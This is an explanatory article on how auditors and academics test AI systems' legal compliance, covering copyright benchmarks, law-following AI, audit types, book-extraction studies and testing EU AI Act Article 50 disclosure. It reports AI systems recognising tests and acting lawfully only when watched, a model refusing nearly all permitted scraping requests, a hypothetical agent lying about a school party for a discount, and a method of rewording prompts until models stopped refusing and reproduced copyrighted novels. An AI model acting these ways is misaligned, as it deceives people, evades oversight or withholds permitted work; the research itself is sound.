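# Independent Auditors and Academic Researchers as Evaluators of AI Legal Compliance

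## What does it mean for AI to comply with the law, and who checks it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take actions as well as produce text. They buy goods, run software and publish web pages for their users, and the law regulates many of these acts when a person does them. The companies that build the systems also have legal duties, a growing number of them specific to AI. These companies mostly check for themselves whether their systems act lawfully and whether they are meeting their own duties. Professional auditors and researchers at universities and similar bodies also do some of the checking. How much these outsiders can add depends a good deal on what they are allowed to see and publish.

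### One picture, two legal questions

Suppose a company that sells hiking holidays asks an AI agent to finish its home page. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as a browser or a file store, as well as writing text. The page needs a large photograph at the top, and the agent can choose one from a folder of landscapes. Half come from the US National Park Service and are in the public domain, so anyone may use them. The other half come from a commercial picture library and are under copyright. The two sets look alike, and none of the pictures has a watermark. The agent can tell them apart only by using a tool to read the copyright notice in each file's metadata.

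*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tested agents running on eleven language models by having them choose a picture for a web page from a folder. The folder always contained a suitable picture that was lawful to use. When the request didn't mention copyright, even the best agent picked a protected photograph in 38% of runs, close to the 36% for human volunteers.

A company that publishes such a photograph without a licence infringes US copyright law, unless a defence applies. Conduct compliance means that the agent's act stays within the law that would bind a person or company doing the same thing. Developer compliance means that the developer, the company that built and trained the model, meets its own legal duties. For instance, it may have to publish and follow a safety framework, a written account of how it looks for dangerous abilities in its models and what it does when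 it finds them.

The two questions require different evidence. The picture the agent submitted and a log of the files it opened are nearly enough to settle the first. The second requires someone to read the developer's documents and perhaps interview its staff. A good result on one is also weak evidence of a good result on the other. A developer could fully follow its safety framework while agents running on its model infringe copyright every day, since the framework may not mention copyright. The holiday company is the deployer here because it put the agent to use, and it may be held responsible for publishing the picture whatever the developer did.

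### The missing legal person

A legal person is a human or an organisation that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. AI systems, unlike corporations, are not currently legal persons, so nobody can sue an AI agent and, strictly speaking, it has no legal duties to break. A tester who wants to score its conduct therefore has to judge it by the duties of a human or an organisation.

Evaluators can test AI systems against the legal rules that would apply to a human actor. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) suggest this standard in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, whether or not those rules actually apply to AI systems. Legislators have taken the same approach in two state laws on the most capable models, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both refer to the risk of a model engaging in conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human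 committed it.

Alternatively, the tester can start from a duty that a company already owes. A hospital, for example, owes its patients a standard of care and may not discriminate between them, and both duties still apply when software does part of the diagnosis. The tester then checks whether the hospital breaches either duty by using the system.

The choice matters most where the law depends on a state of mind. Civil copyright infringement in the United States does not require intent, so the picture test can score the act alone. Fraud requires intent, and as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge, concepts such as intent do not transfer straightforwardly to AI systems. Working from the company's duty avoids some of this difficulty because people at the company have intentions, but the tester then needs to find out what they knew.

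### Law-following AI

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors would go further and place duties on the agents directly. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, proposes treating AI agents as "legal actors", which owe duties even if they hold no rights. Developers would have to build agents that are loyal to their users but refuse to break the law for them. The article contrasts these with AI henchmen, which break the law when the gain to their user outweighs the risk of trouble. A henchman may well obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who drives under the speed limit.

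Tests may fail to distinguish a henchman from a law-following agent, because the two would act alike wherever detection looks likely, and it may look likely during a test. Kolt and colleagues list the ability to recognise safety tests among the known problems of current systems. A good score is therefore better evidence of how a system behaves under observation than of how it behaves in general.

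The proposal gives the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (civil liability for harm) much higher priority than niche rules. It does not require an agent to obey every statute, and it would let an agent run some legal risk. It argues that the case is strongest for agents that do government work, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits after the event.

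More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss law-following AI, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) record their disagreements in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some participants thought that ordinary liability, adapted from the rules that make employers answer for their employees, would give private companies enough reason to keep their AI agents lawful. Others doubted this because insurers would often end up paying, and insurance seems to have done little to improve cybersecurity. Few disputed that liability is a weaker check on government AI agents.

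There was also some worry that agents could obey the law too strictly. Legislators write certain rules without expecting them to be fully enforced, and an agent that follows those rules to the letter gives them a force nobody intended. Zero violations may therefore be the wrong target for some laws. An agent can also avoid violations by refusing to work. In *ScrapeBench*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) found that one model refused almost every request to copy pages from websites with no ban on copying when the user had told it to ignore the sites' terms.

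### Tests, audits and the people who run them

Any such policy needs a way to decide whether a given agent is law-following enough. An evaluation is a structured test or review that produces evidence for this decision by showing how an AI system behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and a fixed scoring method, so that results from different systems can be compared. The picture test is a benchmark whose main score is the violation rate, here the share of runs in which the agent chose a protected image. Red-teaming is a less standardized evaluation in which people deliberately look for failures, for example by telling the agent in many different ways that licences don't matter.

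An audit is broader than any of these. ANSI, the American standards institute, quotes the international definition of an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. The process ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. An auditor may run a benchmark, but may also spend days reading company records such as board minutes.

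Standards bodies sort audits by who carries them out:

- In a first-party audit, as ASQ, a quality-management association, describes it, an organisation's own employees examine it, though not ones with a vested interest in the area under review. A developer testing its model before release is in roughly this position.
- In a second-party audit a customer examines a supplier. The holiday company could try out the agent before paying for it. It would have no particular reason to tell other buyers what it found.
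- A third-party audit is the work of an independent outside body. The international wording, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces, includes certification bodies and government agencies.

Academic researchers are also outside the company, but a study like *Copyright-Bench* is not an audit. No developer commissioned Hui and colleagues, and they did not conclude whether any developer had met its duties.

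### The argument for outside testing

Kolt and colleagues, seventeen authors who include lawyers and computer scientists, argue that companies should not be the only ones checking whether their AI systems comply with the law. They write about "legal alignment", the design of AI systems that operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Some developers already instruct their models to obey the law. Testing is needed to find out whether the models do so, but most legal tests of AI instead measure how well a model performs legal work, such as research or exam questions.

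On their account, AI companies should certainly test for compliance. A developer cannot improve what it does not measure, and only select people, such as employees, can see the training data and later training stages of the leading commercial models. But the developer also has an incentive to game the test. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A developer that trains for a high compliance score may, without meaning to, produce a system that breaks the law in ways the test misses. Users are poorly placed to notice, because the details of law's role in a model's design mostly stay private.

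Kolt and colleagues therefore conclude that independent people must be able to scrutinise the companies' evaluations and run their own. They want academic researchers and external auditors to build the tools for this and communicate the findings openly. Published findings let users who read about a failure demand better or go elsewhere, and give policymakers grounds to step in.

This is a research agenda more than a finding. The authors call their discussion of evaluation deliberately forward-looking, and they do not base their argument on any comparison between outside tests and developers' own. Noam Kolt, the survey's lead author, also co-authored *Copyright-Bench* and *ScrapeBench*, which are the kind of work the survey calls for. The point about incentives still seems sound. The authors are also careful about what a pass would mean, since a developer or user may still be liable for harm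 from a system designed to follow the law.

The proposed methods include broad benchmarks that cover different areas of law and different countries, and manual review by legal experts, who can catch what a benchmark misses. Agents would be tested in environments that capture actions as well as text, and compared with humans on the same tasks. Sensitivity analysis repeats a test under altered settings to find out whether a result reflects the system or merely the set-up. Red-teaming looks for the worst case, and observational studies examine what systems do in real use. An outsider can manage several of these with an ordinary customer account, but observational studies are harder because the companies hold most of the records.

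### Whether to require it

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make a wider case for outside checks on the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They write about safety and security, but much of their argument also applies to legal compliance. A developer judges whether its product is ready while competing to sell it, and they describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. The same pressure affects what a company publishes, and readers can rarely tell whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts, and a group of machine-learning engineers may include no one who understands employment law.

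The paper cites pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. These results support outside testing, but they are weaker evidence for using private auditors to find breaches of law, because the testers were government bodies looking for safety faults. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and have an interest in wider demand for such evaluations.

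For its March 2024 AI accountability report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, weighed public comments on whether governments should compel companies to submit to independent evaluation. The chapter *Independent Evaluations* (2024) accepts that companies' own assessments were then more mature than outside ones and benefited from better access to the relevant material, but judges them unlikely to be sufficient. A second chapter, *Required Evaluations* (2024), supports regulatory requirements for independent evaluation "where warranted" and discusses the objections.

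Commenters disagreed about cost. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology centre put an audit at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Certification Working Group called the expense modest next to the cost of development. They can both be right, because the sum is trivial for a company training the largest models but could be ruinous for a firm selling hiking holidays. A lot therefore depends on whom the requirement covers. Cost is also a reason to make audits mandatory. Brundage and colleagues point out that under a voluntary scheme, careful developers bear the expense while careless ones make similar claims for less.

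Commenters also objected that there were few standards to audit against. HRPA, writing about AI in employment, said that mature and accepted standards for bias and fairness did not yet exist. This objection is weaker for conduct compliance. The Copyright Act, for example, already provides a rule, though someone still has to turn it into a test for each country. For developer compliance, the objection's strength depends on how precisely the law states the duty, which is one reason the wording of the new audit laws matters.

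Some companies feared that audits would expose their trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues answer that firms routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential acquirers under controlled terms. NTIA relayed a technical suggestion that auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining the data itself.

The objection about candour is harder to dismiss. BSA, a software industry group, warned that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish their internal assessments, and NTIA agreed that such pressure "may well be counter-productive". Strictly, this objection applies to publishing a company's own assessments, not to outsiders testing the product and publishing their results, which is how most testing of conduct compliance works. It is more relevant to audits of developer compliance, because internal assessments are a large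 part of the evidence and staff may write them less candidly if they expect an auditor to read them.

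## What can academics do that paid auditors cannot, and the reverse?

Most people who test AI products from outside and publish their findings do not also go into companies and read their files. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) traces the two jobs to different origins. Modern financial auditing began in 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements so that shareholders could hold professional managers to account. Mökander adopts the accounting scholar Michael Power's view that the main function of financial auditing is to produce comfort.

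Social scientists use the word "audit" for field experiments, which they have run since the 1950s to catch behaviour that is hard to detect, such as discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and found that those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than similar ones with black-sounding names. *Copyright-Bench*, the picture test, resembles the résumé experiment. Firms such as Deloitte and KPMG, which now sell AI audits, come from accounting instead.

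### The two roles side by side

| | Academic researcher | Independent auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question? | The researcher | A law, a standard or the client |
| What access is usual? | Whatever a customer or downloader gets | Internal documents and staff, sometimes the model, on agreed terms |
| Who controls the result? | The researcher, who normally publishes it | Often the client, unless a law requires disclosure |
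| Does the work recur? | Seldom, and nobody has to repeat it | Often, where a rule sets a schedule |
| What standard applies? | Peer review and replication | Set criteria and professional rules, still immature for AI |
| Who answers for errors? | The authors, mainly with their reputations | The firm, which may face a lawsuit or lose its accreditation |

Academics' biggest advantage is probably that they can ask questions that no client would pay for and no standard yet mentions. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from facial recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested vendors' systems, but for years it did not measure whether they worked equally well for different groups. *Gender Shades*, an outside study of software that classifies faces by gender, found it significantly more accurate for lighter-skinned men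 than for darker-skinned women. NIST had overlooked that the systems it tested were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The same freedom makes academics unreliable as a regular check. Raji and colleagues warn that they may concentrate on novel questions, which other people may not need answered. Repeating last year's test on this year's model is routine work for an audit firm, but an academic would have difficulty publishing the result.

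Auditors have better access than academics, at least in established fields. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems, in areas including nursing homes, children's products and greenhouse gas emissions, and all of them gave auditors some access to confidential information. AI companies can be less forthcoming, even with auditors they have hired. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit that reviewed the documentation of just one of its assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Readers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see the results. Raji and colleagues think an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable from first-party audit" if the company picks the auditor, pays and sets the scope, and little happens afterwards.

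### Getting books out of language models

Research on copyrighted books shows academics at their most useful. In dozens of lawsuits, authors have accused AI developers of building models that store copies of their books. The developers typically reply that a model contains only statistical correlations. The dispute is mainly about developer compliance, because the developer copied the books for training and may distribute the resulting model. It also involves conduct compliance when the model reproduces a book for a user.

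Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, set out to measure how much of each book a model retains. They chose 14 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection on which several developers had trained. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), starting a new passage roughly every ten characters. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. This is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

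p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Because the token probabilities are multiplied, a model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of getting all 50 right. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if this chance, p, was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training had ended. Only boilerplate, such as copyright notices, and popular quotations passed the threshold.

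Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but averages had hidden striking exceptions. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages sampled across Books3, but its memorised passages covered about 96.3% of the first Harry Potter novel. Given the book's first few words, it generated a near-exact copy of the rest. Memorised passages covered less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta, in every model.

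The calculation requires probabilities that commercial services do not provide. In a follow-up, *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used four companies' developer interfaces. They gave each system the opening of a book and told it to continue word for word. If that worked, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent variants of the instruction with swapped letters and shuffled words until one worked. For the Harry Potter novel, this took 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1.

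The best runs recovered 95.8% of the novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. These figures are for one heavily memorised book, with settings chosen to extract as much as possible from each system. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books in all, and most of the experiments yielded 10% or less. They warn against using the figures to rank the companies.

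The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the paper does not link this to the disclosure. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

An auditor hired by one of these companies would probably have needed its consent to publish anything similar, but could have investigated why the models memorised so much. Cooper and colleagues point out that memorisation depends considerably on a developer's choices during training, such as whether it removes duplicate texts from the training data. The evidence of what a developer did, and whether it knew the risk, is in the company's records, which academics cannot normally see.

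### From a measurement to a verdict

Before calling any of this infringement, a court would have to decide whether a model that has memorised a book counts as a copy of it under the Copyright Act. If it does, fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying, might still excuse the developer. The court would also have to decide who is responsible for a copied output. Cooper and colleagues think the case against the developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the text than when someone, perhaps a plaintiff's lawyer, has to send thousands of prompts to get it.

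The 0.1% threshold is a scientific choice. It is strict enough to rule out chance, but the researchers accept that the law may need a different threshold, because a passage that appears once in a thousand attempts may do little practical harm. Experiments can't settle what the legal threshold should be, but a court can decide it after hearing both sides, and its decision binds them. The court can also award statutory damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work and might order the destruction of a model.

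Auditors, like academics, judge compliance by somebody's reading of the law, so a company that passes an audit can still lose in court if the judge reads the statute differently. Courts in different countries may also disagree. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling against OpenAI, under appeal when they wrote, in which the court found that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies.

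American courts have so far favoured developers more. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, Sag (2026) counts two district courts that have held that training on copyrighted books is fair use, in cases against Anthropic and Meta. According to Ahmed and colleagues, both courts noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works. Such evidence would have helped some authors more than others. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised hardly any of *Sandman Slim* but most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another author in the Meta case. Cooper and colleagues therefore think class actions, in which one suit stands for all authors, are a bad fit for claims about memorisation.

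The Meta case may not be over, because thirteen authors have asked the judge for permission to appeal, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. The published report of *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) describes fair use as highly dependent on the facts, with few bright-line rules, so better measurements could plausibly lead another court to a different result.

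Lawyers have begun to present the studies to judges, mostly in amicus briefs, submissions from people who are not parties to the case. The Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), made jointly with two other publishing bodies, concerns a suit against the AI companies Databricks and MosaicML, which say that their models do not reproduce the plaintiffs' books. The publishers respond by quoting Ahmed and colleagues' conclusion that it "can be feasible" to extract large quantities of copyrighted text from commercial models. But neither extraction study tested a Databricks or MosaicML model, and most of the experiments extracted little text. The judge will have to decide how far a finding about other companies' models applies to these. PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026) gives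 the new hearing date as 18 December 2026.

The earlier study, by Cooper and colleagues, also appears in the litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft, where it supports a rather different argument. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, filed a brief in support of neither party, but he argues that the training strongly favours fair use. He cites the study in a section on why courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reported on 11 November that the judge had approved 56 amicus briefs but not yet taken up the fair use question.

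Academics lose control of their findings when their papers are used in litigation. Lawyers can quote a paper's strongest sentence in a brief and omit its qualifications. Because a paper can't be cross-examined, a court that wants to test the evidence properly needs an expert witness who can answer questions about it.

### What a signed opinion adds

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other standard. The auditor uses public criteria, each clear enough that the available evidence can show whether the system meets it, and the system complies only if it meets them all. Lam, Davidovic and their colleagues are affiliated with BABL AI, a company that has carried out such audits under New York City's law on hiring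 software, so they know the practical problems but also have a stake in the method.

Suppose a law requires a developer to follow its own safety framework. "Follow" is too vague to audit, so the criteria might be whether the developer ran every test listed in the framework before releasing a model, and whether the person named in the framework approved the release. The auditor would begin with questionnaires or interviews to understand the system, then collect documents from the company and check them against each criterion. An academic with only a customer account could not check either criterion.

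Lam and colleagues prefer auditors to verify the company's own tests instead of running new ones, because verification is cheaper for large companies and an auditor who ran the tests would be judging their own work. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. This trade-off looks less attractive for conduct compliance, because an auditor who only reads the company's results on copyright, for example, will miss any infringement that the company's tests were too weak to find.

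An academic paper reports what researchers found in the cases they examined. The extraction studies needed only one successful run to prove that a system could reproduce most of a novel, but no number of failed runs would have proved that it could not. A buyer or regulator often wants something closer to proof that a system does not have a problem. An auditor can partly provide this by stating that the system met every criterion on a published list, including those that produced no notable findings. The opinion is a pass or a fail, so other people can act on it without evaluating the system themselves.

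An auditor can also face consequences for a bad audit. Lam and colleagues mention potential liability for false assurance. Raji and colleagues describe how the US food safety regulator can withdraw an auditor's accreditation if a supplier the auditor certified is later linked to an outbreak of illness. Investors in American public companies can look up which firm audited the accounts and, since a recent change, which partner was responsible.

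Much of this is still missing for AI. When Lam and colleagues wrote, there were no agreed standards or official certification bodies, and most AI audits disclosed neither their procedures nor their outcomes, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients. An AI auditor's signature therefore gives less assurance than a financial auditor's, at least until somebody can penalise careless AI auditors. It's also unclear how well the various audit procedures work. Mökander observes that policymakers and technology companies both have an interest in promoting audits, and concludes that it falls to academic researchers to study whether audits are feasible and effective.

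### Watchdogs, government testers and regulators

Non-profit watchdogs choose their own questions, as academics do, but usually to bring about a particular change. Some also go to court. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented housing groups, a trade union and individual job seekers in a dispute with Facebook over discriminatory advertising. Raji and colleagues report that the ACLU had to demand access to study Facebook's ad delivery system as part of a legal settlement. Facebook said it would stop the discrimination, but repeated outside audits found it was continuing in job and housing advertisements. A watchdog's commitment to a cause is a reason to check its method carefully, though Mökander notes that activist and explanatory research overlap in practice.

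Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can get access that companies would be slow to give a campaign group. They can also protect trade secrets by technical means, as NIST does by having vendors run their models through a special interface for its face recognition tests. These institutes mostly lack the power to punish anyone, and they can spend years measuring the wrong thing, as NIST's record shows.

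Regulators have more power to investigate and to act on what they find. They can usually compel a company to hand over documents, and some can impose penalties, which the company may challenge in court. In the public inspection schemes that Raji and colleagues surveyed, the regulator also selects and pays the auditor. But regulators have limited capacity. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2022 would have created 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission because the agency lacked the staff for this work. Regulators therefore depend on outsiders to identify what they should investigate.

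### Why outsiders need institutions

*Outsider Oversight* argues for a way to make that dependence work. It notes that academics, journalists and civil society groups had uncovered some of the most serious known harms from algorithms, while most policy proposals focused on audits that companies would commission and control. After examining what makes outside scrutiny effective in other industries, it concludes that requiring audits achieves little without institutions to support the people doing them.

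"Outsider Oversight" proposes a national incident reporting system to show auditors which products to examine. In nursing homes, complaints predicted how well a home would do at later inspections, but they are an uneven guide because residents of poorer neighbourhoods may be less likely to file them. The paper also proposes an oversight board that would set rules on independence and could vet outsiders for access to company systems. It describes the lack of access as the most significant weakness of AI auditing.

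The third proposal is to accredit auditors, including journalists, law firms and public interest groups as well as academics. Training does seem to matter. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. The final proposal is a register of the results of every audit, at least in summary. The paper cites an analysis of monitoring by the accounting firm PwC, which had missed major violations partly because managers screened the information its auditors saw. The audits were confidential, so other researchers and campaigners could not check them.

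The evidence for these proposals is suggestive at best. Raji and colleagues call it selective and incomplete, and acknowledge that the measures may work only in combination, since access may be of little use to an auditor who is not independent. Findings about restaurants and nursing homes may also not apply well to companies whose products change every few months. Accreditation makes sense as a condition for seeing confidential material, but requiring researchers to have it before they test a public product would be a step backwards.

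Cooper's and Ahmed's teams did their research without any of this, using downloaded models and commercial interfaces. The proposals would matter more for evaluating developer compliance, where most of the evidence is inside the company.

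## How is a legal rule turned into a test?

An outsider can check compliance with some legal duties without seeing a company's records. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and anyone who uses the system can see whether it tells them. A tester still has to make quite a few decisions to turn this short provision into a violation rate.

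The same steps work for most rules. The tester chooses a jurisdiction and a provision, identifies whom the provision binds, and breaks it into elements. They then write a scenario in which the system could act lawfully or unlawfully, and define what counts as a breach. They run the scenario many times, score each run, and have lawyers review the scores.

### Whose law, and whose duty?

Kolt and colleagues list several ways to choose the jurisdiction, including where the AI system operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer or user is. These places can be in different countries. The AI Act largely settles the question for Article 50, because it covers companies that put a system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It usually also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

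The text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page requires the "provider" of any AI system intended to interact directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are interacting with AI. The provider need not give notice if the AI's involvement is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or if the law authorises the system for detecting or prosecuting crime. The crime exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes. Under Article 50(5), the notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction.

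The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. A regulation amending the Act entered into force six days earlier and postponed some other deadlines, but the law firm COBALT confirms that it did not change this one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), issued on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the duty. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are a good indication of how regulators will apply it.

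Suppose a company that sells hiking holidays buys an AI agent from a software firm to book beds in mountain huts by email. The software firm is the provider because it sells the agent under its own name. The holiday company is the deployer, though it would be the provider if it had commissioned the agent and run it under its own name. A third company may have trained the agent's language model, but Article 50 does not expressly apply to models.

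The test therefore concerns developer compliance, or more exactly the provider's compliance, whichever company that is. Conduct compliance doesn't arise, because a human booking clerk has no equivalent duty. The evidence still comes from what the agent does, and the tester should use the product as the software firm sells it. If the product puts an AI label at the top of each email, a tester who prompts the underlying model directly won't see the label and may report a breach that did not happen.

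### One email to a mountain hut

The European Commission identifies four elements that bring a system within Article 50(1). The notice itself and the two exceptions make seven.

| Element | Under the guidelines | In the hut scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system | Excludes simple automatic replies, such as traditional out-of-office emails | The agent runs on a language model |
| Intended to interact | Requires a two-way exchange, though one message and one reply are enough | The agent sends emails and answers them |
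| Directly | Excludes replies that staff have properly reviewed and sent themselves | Emails go out without review |
| With natural persons | Excludes background traffic between machines | Each hut has a named warden |
| Notice | Must be clear and come by the first interaction | The tester examines the first email |
| Not obvious | The exception requires "almost no doubt" in an average person's mind | The email looks like any other |
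| Not law enforcement | The exception covers, for example, undercover AI agents | The agent books beds |

The scenario fixes six of the seven conditions in advance so that only the notice can vary. Otherwise a provider could answer every failed run by arguing that the law did not apply. The exception for obvious cases needs the most care. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use qualifies for it, while a helpdesk chatbot does not if users may mistake its replies for a person's. A tester can avoid deciding exactly where the exception begins by choosing a scenario that clearly falls outside it.

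The agent's instructions might ask it to book eight beds for a night in July and sign its emails "Anna, bookings team". It can sign as Anna and still write that it is an AI agent, or it can let the warden assume that Anna is a real person. It can get the beds either way. If the instructions told it to identify itself, the test would mostly measure whether it follows instructions, and if the booking tool left no room for a notice, the agent could not comply. A second version without the false name would show how much the name affects whether the agent discloses that it is an AI.

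In the European Commission's view, the provider must ensure that its system keeps informing people whoever deploys it, so the software firm can't simply blame the holiday company for inventing her.

A script or another language model can play the warden, so that nobody is deceived. The test must give the agent some reason to think the warden is human, because the agent does not have to identify itself as an AI to another machine.

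The tester should define a breach before seeing any results. The European Commission gives examples of notices that are not enough on their own, such as a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can read, a vague word like "assistant", and the statement "this system uses LLMs". A workable definition would count the first email as a breach unless it states in plain words that the writer is an AI system. "Automated booking service" is a harder case, and the tester could report the violation rate both with and without such phrases.

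Two further checks deserve separate scores. The first is whether Anna discloses that she is an AI if the warden replies by asking whether she is a real person, because the guidelines require disclosure whenever someone asks. The second is whether she reveals on whose behalf she is acting. The guidelines require this of agents too, but Article 50(1) doesn't mention it, so a provider could reasonably dispute a breach that rests on it.

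Language models give different answers to the same request, so a single run proves little. The tester repeats the scenario with different huts, dates and languages. Kolt and colleagues also suggest varying the tools available to the agent and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

Suppose the agent leaves out the notice in 4 of 100 first emails. The provider may not have broken the law, because Article 50(1) regulates how the provider designs the system and sets no tolerable failure rate. But the European Commission expects providers to inform people "effectively and consistently", which a 4% failure rate hardly satisfies. An outsider with such a result can complain to the authorities, who can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

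### When the rule is "take reasonable care"

Article 50(1) suits testing because most of it depends on something anyone can observe, such as whether an email contains the notice. Legislators leave courts to work out the details of a standard such as reasonable care case by case, so a tester has to guess what a court would decide. Article 50(1) also contains a standard, in its exception for obvious cases. A tester could show the emails to several hundred people and ask whether a human wrote them, but the provision has no threshold for how many must answer correctly.

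O'Keefe and colleagues describe some attempts to measure reasonableness. One study compared language models' judgments with human jurors' on whether failing to take a precaution was negligent. Scholars generally think the precaution's cost and effectiveness should matter most, but the jurors' judgments depended more on how common the precaution was, and so did the models'. A model like this might help a tester predict a jury's verdict.

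Some scholars recommend that courts hold AI systems to a higher standard than people. Under one proposal, an AI system behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all actors, human and AI, who do the same kind of thing. A tester could then check compliance by comparing injury rates, but would need reliable figures for everyone else.

Intent is also hard to test. If the agent tells a hut that its eight adult hikers are a school party, the tester can prove that the statement is false, but not what the agent intended or whether it intended anything. Unlike fraud, a breach of Article 50(1) does not require intent, though the authorities may consider it when they set a fine.

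O'Keefe and colleagues report that most participants in a Cambridge workshop favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, the view that a system has whatever mental state best explains its behaviour. A tester could apply this by changing one fact at a time. If the agent invents the school party only at huts that give schools a discount, an intention to get the discount explains the pattern better than random error does. Many participants remained sceptical about attributing mental states to AI systems at all, and a judge might be too.

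The same action can be legal or illegal depending on context, such as whether the agent has a licence for a photograph it publishes. The scenario must therefore include the deciding fact somewhere the agent can find it. The law also differs between countries and changes over time, so a violation rate is valid only for one jurisdiction at one date.

### Code, lawyers or an AI judge

The cheapest way to score a run is a fixed check, a few lines of code that inspect what the agent did. This works well when the breach leaves a clear record, such as the file the agent chose. The code gives the same answer every time, and anybody can read it. Fixed checks work poorly on ordinary language. A check that searches for "AI" would pass an email praising the hut's AI weather forecasts and fail one that reads "I am a computer program, not a person".

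Lawyers can read the whole exchange and handle unforeseen phrases, but they are slow and expensive. An AI judge, a language model that grades each run as pass or fail, can apply written criteria to thousands of emails at little cost, but it makes mistakes, and they may all go in the same direction. A sensible tester would probably use code to check acts and an AI judge to check wording, and have lawyers read a sample of the runs. The sample has to include runs that the judge passed, or nobody will discover the breaches it missed.

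Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, which they first posted in October 2025, measured how closely language models match legal experts' judgements under the AI Act. They studied developer compliance, so the models read companies' technical documents and not agents' emails. Real documents of this kind are mostly confidential. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, write fictional ones in three stages:

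1. The model described AI systems for eight uses that the Act treats as high-risk, such as credit scoring and exam proctoring.
2. For each system, it wrote instructions on whether and how to breach one of five articles of the Act. These cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to fit each set of instructions.

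This produced 120 excerpts. The researchers steered a third of them towards compliance and the rest towards a breach.

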